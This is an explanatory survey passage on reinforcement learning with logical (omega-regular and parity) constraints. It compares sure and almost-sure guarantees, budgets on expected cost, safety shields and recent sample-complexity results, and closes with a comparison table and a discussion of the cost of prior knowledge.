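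Within a single end component where the agent can satisfy the objective surely from every state, the sure and almost-sure benchmarks are equal, since both are the value of the best good component. Requiring sure satisfaction there may require infinite memory and leave a small risk of giving up, but it doesn't lower the reward the agent can aim for. In a larger MDP, it can lower that reward, because the agent must avoid any region where only almost-sure satisfaction is possible, such as the three-state example without action a, however high the reward there.

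### Several end components

Many MDPs contain several maximal end components, which are end components not contained in a larger one. The agent may be able to move from one to another but can't be sure of getting back. For this case, Křetínský and colleagues give a conditional guarantee that, among the runs that end in a given component, a share of at least 1 − γ has a mean payoff within ε of that component's benchmark. The guarantee applies to every maximal end component that contains a good end component and in which the run ends with positive probability.

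Under the sure constraint, the agent follows the fallback until it enters such a component, then starts the three-stage strategy. If it gives up there, the fallback may take it out of the component. It starts learning again only when it enters a component it has not yet tried.

The agent has to start again when it moves to a new component, even though it has already used up its small risk of failure. Suppose that 99 per cent of the runs stay in a first component with a near-optimal reward, while in the other 1 per cent the agent gives up and moves to a second component. If it kept following the fallback there, all the runs that end in the second component might have a poor reward, and the guarantee for that component would fail. Under the almost-sure constraint the agent never gives up, so it can remain in the first suitable component it enters, and finite memory is enough.

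Like the guarantees for a partly known support, this one does not ensure that the agent ends up in a good component. As Křetínský, Michel and colleagues point out, no learner can guarantee the overall optimum, because it has to decide where to stay with limited knowledge. If the current component yields an average reward of 0.6 and the next is unexplored, moving on might raise the average to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1, and the agent does not know how likely either outcome is.

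Křetínský and colleagues leave this choice to the designer. The simplest option is to head for a component from which no other is reachable, so the fallback can't lead the agent away. Their more general strategy also lets the agent stay in an earlier component if the reward is satisfactory, or leave to look for a better one if it is not. They suggest modelling the choice as a Canadian traveller problem, in which a traveller has a map but learns whether a road is blocked only on reaching it.

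### The cost of computing the fallback

To compute the fallback for sure satisfaction, the agent must solve a parity game, which took quasi-polynomial time in 2018. Newer results improve on this. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of manuscripts by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes quasi-polynomial algorithms for parity games and for two more general classes, mean-payoff and stochastic games. In November 2026, Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* reported a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the optimal strategy in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information.

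In these games, two opponents and chance move a token around a graph, and both players see everything. One can translate a parity game into such a game in polynomial time, first by replacing priorities with rewards and penalties so large that the smallest recurring priority determines the sign of the average. The agent can therefore compute this fallback in polynomial time, just like the one for almost-sure satisfaction. But this hardly changes the total effort, because the agent computes the fallback only once, while the worst-case bound on its exploration still grows exponentially with the number of states.

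## How does the approach differ from constrained and safe reinforcement learning?

Work on safe reinforcement learning usually gives the agent a numerical limit instead of a logical requirement. In a constrained MDP, every step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises its average reward while keeping its expected average cost within a limit. For example, a wireless transmitter may have to minimise its power use while keeping the average delay below a set value.

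### Budgets on expected cost

A limit on an expected penalty guarantees little about any single run. Suppose a robot can settle in either of two regions that it cannot leave. Only one region carries a penalty, which is 1 per step, and the expected average penalty per step must be at most 0.1. A strategy that enters that region with probability 0.1 meets the limit, although one run in ten incurs the penalty at every step forever. Under a parity constraint, the set of runs that violate the objective must have probability zero.

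A budget also can't express "recharge again and again" exactly. If the designer requires the robot to spend 1 per cent of its time at the charging station, the robot will keep recharging, but it gives up 1 per cent of its working time, which the logical objective doesn't demand. If the designer requires 0 per cent, the robot need not recharge at all. The omega-regular objective lets the robot recharge more and more rarely, as long as it never stops.

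While the agent is learning, it doesn't know which strategies are within budget, so it sometimes exceeds the budget. Researchers measure this by the violation, the total cost above budget over T steps, and bound it together with the regret. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, prove bounds of order T^(2/3) on both for MDPs whose rewards and probabilities are linear in known features. The best earlier bounds for an efficient algorithm were of order T^(3/4). For finite MDPs, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, achieve with high probability a rate of √T, the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, violations of T^(3/4), T^(2/3) and √T over a million steps exceed the budget by an average of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.001 per step.

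A common older method puts a price on cost and adjusts it during learning, so the reward that the agent is trying to maximise keeps changing. Yu and colleagues instead make the overspending so far, z, part of the state. At each step the agent receives its reward plus Φ(z) − Φ(z′), where z′ is the updated overspending. The function Φ is zero while the agent has not overspent. Above that it grows quadratically at first and then linearly, so no single step carries a huge penalty. Over the whole run the intermediate terms cancel, and the agent's total is

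total reward − Φ(overspending at the end).

Only overspending that the agent has not offset by the end therefore counts as a violation. This makes sense for power or delay, where an hour below the budget can compensate for one above it, but not for collisions. A stricter measure gives no credit for savings. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm that keeps the total violation under this measure almost constant as the number of training episodes T grows, but its regret is of order T^(5/6). The agent may still exceed the budget early on, and the measure is based on the expected use of the budget under each episode's strategy, not the actual use in that episode.

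The average-reward bounds also assume that the MDP is weakly communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, except for some states that it eventually leaves for good under every strategy. A robot that can work forever but might also enter an inescapable crash state violates this assumption. The bounds therefore apply only where the agent can recover from its mistakes, or after someone has removed the actions that could lead to a crash.

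### Removing unsafe actions before learning

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) start with a safety requirement in temporal logic and an abstraction of the environment, a coarse model of what each action can lead to. They use these to compute a shield, a program that monitors the agent and blocks any action that could make a violation unavoidable. The shield works with any learning algorithm because it does not depend on how the agent learns. In all their test scenarios, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and in most they learned better. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback is that the method needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

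For safety requirements, this two-phase method excludes no acceptable strategy if the model is exact. A violation happens at a definite moment, so it has positive probability whenever it is possible. A strategy that satisfies the requirement almost surely can therefore never take an action that might make a violation unavoidable, and the method removes only those actions. Every remaining strategy is safe, so the agent can explore freely among them. The same reasoning shows that sure and almost-sure satisfaction coincide for safety.

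Liveness requires that something good keeps happening. There may be no actions to remove to enforce it, since no single step away from the charging station is a violation. A shield that blocks only irreversible mistakes would allow every such step, and if recharging earned no reward, a learner that maximises reward would never recharge. Křetínský and colleagues therefore have to interleave learning with checks on the parity objective.

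One could turn the parity objective into a safety objective by setting a deadline, such as "reach the good site after at most n bad outings in a row". Missing a deadline is a definite event, so a shield can prevent it. But a deadline can reduce the reward because, as in the three-state example, an agent with a fixed limit eventually has to give up action b with probability one. Křetínský and colleagues point out that the loss can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose action a earns nothing and b leads to the good site with probability 0.99. Under any fixed limit, the agent ends up playing a forever and averages 0. With a limit that rises after each success, it averages 0.99 with probability as close to one as desired.

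### Why learners need prior knowledge

A shield needs a model because the agent must avoid dangerous actions without trying them. But even a learner that is free to make mistakes needs some information in advance to finish in a known time. A later version of *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives an example in which an agent's goal is to visit a target infinitely often. One action achieves this with probability one half. Another leads to a place from which the agent can return to the target only through a transition of unknown probability β. If β is zero, the first action is best, but if β is positive, however small, the second succeeds with probability one because the agent can return again and again. As with an exit that a run has not yet taken, no fixed number of samples can rule out a tiny β, but on the order of 1/p samples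 are enough if β is known to be either zero or at least p.

Suppose a learner knows the states and actions but not which transitions are possible or any bound on their probabilities. In 2022, Yang, Littman and Carbin, and separately Alur and colleagues, showed that such a learner can't have a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee for temporal-logic objectives in general. This guarantee would ensure a near-optimal strategy with high probability after a number of samples fixed in advance. Yang, Littman and Carbin also showed that the only exceptions are objectives that are always decided within a bounded number of steps, such as "reach the goal within 100 steps". "Never crash" and "recharge again and again" don't qualify.

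In 2024, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi nonetheless gave a PAC algorithm for all omega-regular objectives. This is consistent with the earlier results because the number of samples it needs also depends on the ε-recurrence time, which measures how quickly a strategy converges to satisfying the objective. This time is enormous in an MDP with a tiny β. The algorithm doesn't need the support, but it needs a bound on the recurrence time to determine when to stop.

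In the setting of Křetínský and colleagues, the agent can already tell from the support whether β is zero, and if it is not, π_min bounds it from below. A PAC guarantee requires less knowledge than this, but the extra knowledge lets the agent learn without ever putting the objective at risk, something the PAC algorithms do not offer.

### Recent methods for logical objectives

Kazemi and colleagues study the closest recent counterpart to the 2018 problem. Their agent also has a single uninterrupted run, and it maximises average reward among the strategies most likely to satisfy a logical objective. It is model-free, meaning it learns how good each action is without estimating transition probabilities.

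The objective must be an absolute liveness property, meaning that a run that satisfies it still does so if any finite sequence of events is added to its start. "Recharge again and again" is such a property, unlike "never crash". The MDP must also be communicating, meaning that it is a single end component. Under these two assumptions, the highest achievable probability of satisfying the objective is either zero or one.

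Kazemi and colleagues combine the two goals in a single reward signal by adding one bit to the agent's state:

1. While the bit is 0, the agent receives the ordinary reward. At each step the bit switches to 1 with a small probability β, which the designer chooses.
2. While the bit is 1, every step carries a penalty, until the agent makes progress on the objective, for instance by recharging. Then the bit returns to 0.
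3. The agent may also reset the bit, or the automaton that tracks the objective, at a large cost. These resets keep every combined state reachable but do not change anything in the environment.

An agent that maximises this signal spends most of its time earning reward and occasionally shows that it can still satisfy the objective. For every ε, β can be set small enough and the penalties large enough that the optimal strategy needs only finite memory, comes within ε of the best reward, and satisfies the objective with the highest possible probability.

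To reach the best reward exactly, the agent uses a sequence β(1), β(2), … that tends to zero, so the interruptions become rarer. The theorem covers any such sequence, which seems too broad. If the β(i) have a finite sum, as with β(i) = 2⁻ⁱ, the bit switches to 1 only finitely often with probability one, by the Borel–Cantelli lemma. A robot that recharges only when the bit is 1 would then eventually stop recharging. A sequence that tends to zero more slowly, such as 1/(i + 1), avoids the problem.

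Kazemi and colleagues prove that learning converges to a suitable strategy, but they give no guarantee for the run on which the agent learns. Some objectives don't need one. An agent that keeps exploring a communicating MDP at random still reaches the charging station infinitely often. But if the objective is to stay in one zone from some point on, an agent that never stops exploring will keep leaving the zone.

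The tests with both goals used seven MDPs with 2 to 28 states. The learned strategies satisfied the logical objective with probability one and came within about 0.1 of the optimal reward, each after less than two seconds of training. In tests with the logical objective alone, the largest MDP had 2,592 states and took 1.5 million steps. The researchers tuned the penalties and learning rates by hand because the theoretical thresholds depend on the unknown MDP.

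*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) extends shielding from safety to all omega-regular objectives. The shield corrects a strategy already trained for reward while that strategy is in use. Computing the shield requires only the graph of possible transitions, without probabilities, rewards or access to the training.

The shield sorts critical actions into those the agent must never take, those it must eventually stop taking, and groups from which it must keep taking some action if it keeps returning to the states concerned. It sets the probability of a forbidden action to zero. Each time the agent takes an action it must eventually stop taking, the shield lowers that action's probability, until it reaches zero. Each time the agent passes up the actions in a required group, the shield raises their probabilities, until the agent has to take one. An enforcement parameter controls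 how fast the probabilities change, and the user can adjust it during operation, for example when the battery runs low.

With a small enough enforcement parameter, the shielded strategy's expected average reward is as close as desired to the original strategy's. This holds for objectives that require visiting certain states infinitely often, if the agent can satisfy the objective from every state and the graph is strongly connected, meaning that every state is reachable from every other. For general parity objectives, Anand and colleagues also require that the agent can reach a state with a dominating even priority from every state with an odd priority, either surely or almost surely, depending on the version.

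The three-state example fails this condition in the sure version, because the agent can keep landing at the bad site by chance. The shield would have to phase out b after a limited number of uses, even if they had all gone well. With x = 0.8, every run would then average 0.5. Under the same constraint, Křetínský and colleagues' rising limit lets the agent average 0.8 with probability at least 0.99.

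Anand and colleagues tested their shield on 383 random grid worlds, from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13 cells, with 100,000 steps in each. At a similar average reward, the shield brought the robot to the required cells much more often than adding random actions did. They also used it to make a simulated lunar lander touch down on its pad, when the original strategy had only learned to land safely.

Wagner and colleagues allow a limited risk of violation. Their agent maximises the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, while visiting another set infinitely often with at least a required probability. If that probability is 0.9, one run in ten may fail the constraint. An optimal strategy can be a random choice at the start between two simpler strategies, one better for the constraint and the other better for the objective.

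The learner has a generative model, which lets it sample any action in any state without travelling there. It treats the transitions it has observed as the support, computes the maximal end components and merges each into a single state. What remains is the problem of which component to reach. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs

1/p + B/ε²

samples per state-action pair, where p is the smallest transition probability inside a maximal end component and B bounds the time before a run settles in one. No algorithm can do substantially better. For p = 0.01, B = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,100 samples, ignoring constants. There are no rewards in this problem, so the figure is not directly comparable with the sample bound for average reward.

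| Work | Constraint | Does it hold during learning? | Knowledge assumed | Reward guarantee | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Křetínský and colleagues | Any parity objective, surely or almost surely | Yes | Exact support, π_min, range of rewards | Near-optimal with probability 1−γ in a single end component | Theory only |
| Yu and colleagues (√T bounds) | Average cost within a budget | Only on average, with total violation of order √T | Rewards, costs and some bounds on the MDP; weakly communicating | Regret of order √T | Mainly theory |
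| Alshiekh and colleagues | Safety | Yes | Abstraction that shows which actions are unsafe | Depends on the learner | Several learning tasks |
| Kazemi and colleagues | Absolute liveness, with the highest possible probability | No guarantee | Communicating MDP; suitable penalties | Converges to within ε of the optimum | 2 to 28 states with rewards, up to 2,592 without |
| Anand and colleagues | Any omega-regular objective, surely or almost surely | Not in training, but in all later use | Graph of possible transitions | Close to the unshielded strategy if the graph is suitable | 383 grids of 25 to 169 cells; lunar lander |
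| Wagner and colleagues | Infinitely many visits with a required probability | No | Generative model; bounds B and p | No rewards; probability within ε of the best | Theory only |

### Is the price of the 2018 guarantees too high?

The 2018 approach requires the exact support of the transition function, which the designer of a real robot will rarely know. Exploring for as long as the worst-case bound requires would take billions of years for an MDP with ten states, while Kazemi and colleagues' agents learned good strategies for larger MDPs in seconds.

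The defence for assuming the support is known is that a guarantee on every run, from the first step, requires some knowledge of what the actions can do. An agent could try to learn the support first. With 1,100 samples of an action, it would miss a transition of probability 0.01 only about once in 60,000 attempts. But it could still miss it, and it would have to try the dangerous actions too to collect the samples. The two kinds of shield in the table also need a model or graph supplied beforehand.

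This justifies requiring prior knowledge, but not an exact list. Extra transitions on the list don't affect sure satisfaction, but they can reduce the reward. In an end component that is not good, a single listed transition that does not exist would always make Křetínský and colleagues' agent switch to the fallback, because the agent would never see that transition while exploring.

The exploration times are harder to defend, but they too affect only the reward. A designer can stop exploration after an hour and lose only the guarantee of a near-optimal average, as long as an incomplete model does not trigger the fallback. The designer would then tune the length of exploration by experiment, as Kazemi and colleagues tune their penalties, but the agent would still satisfy the constraint while it learns.
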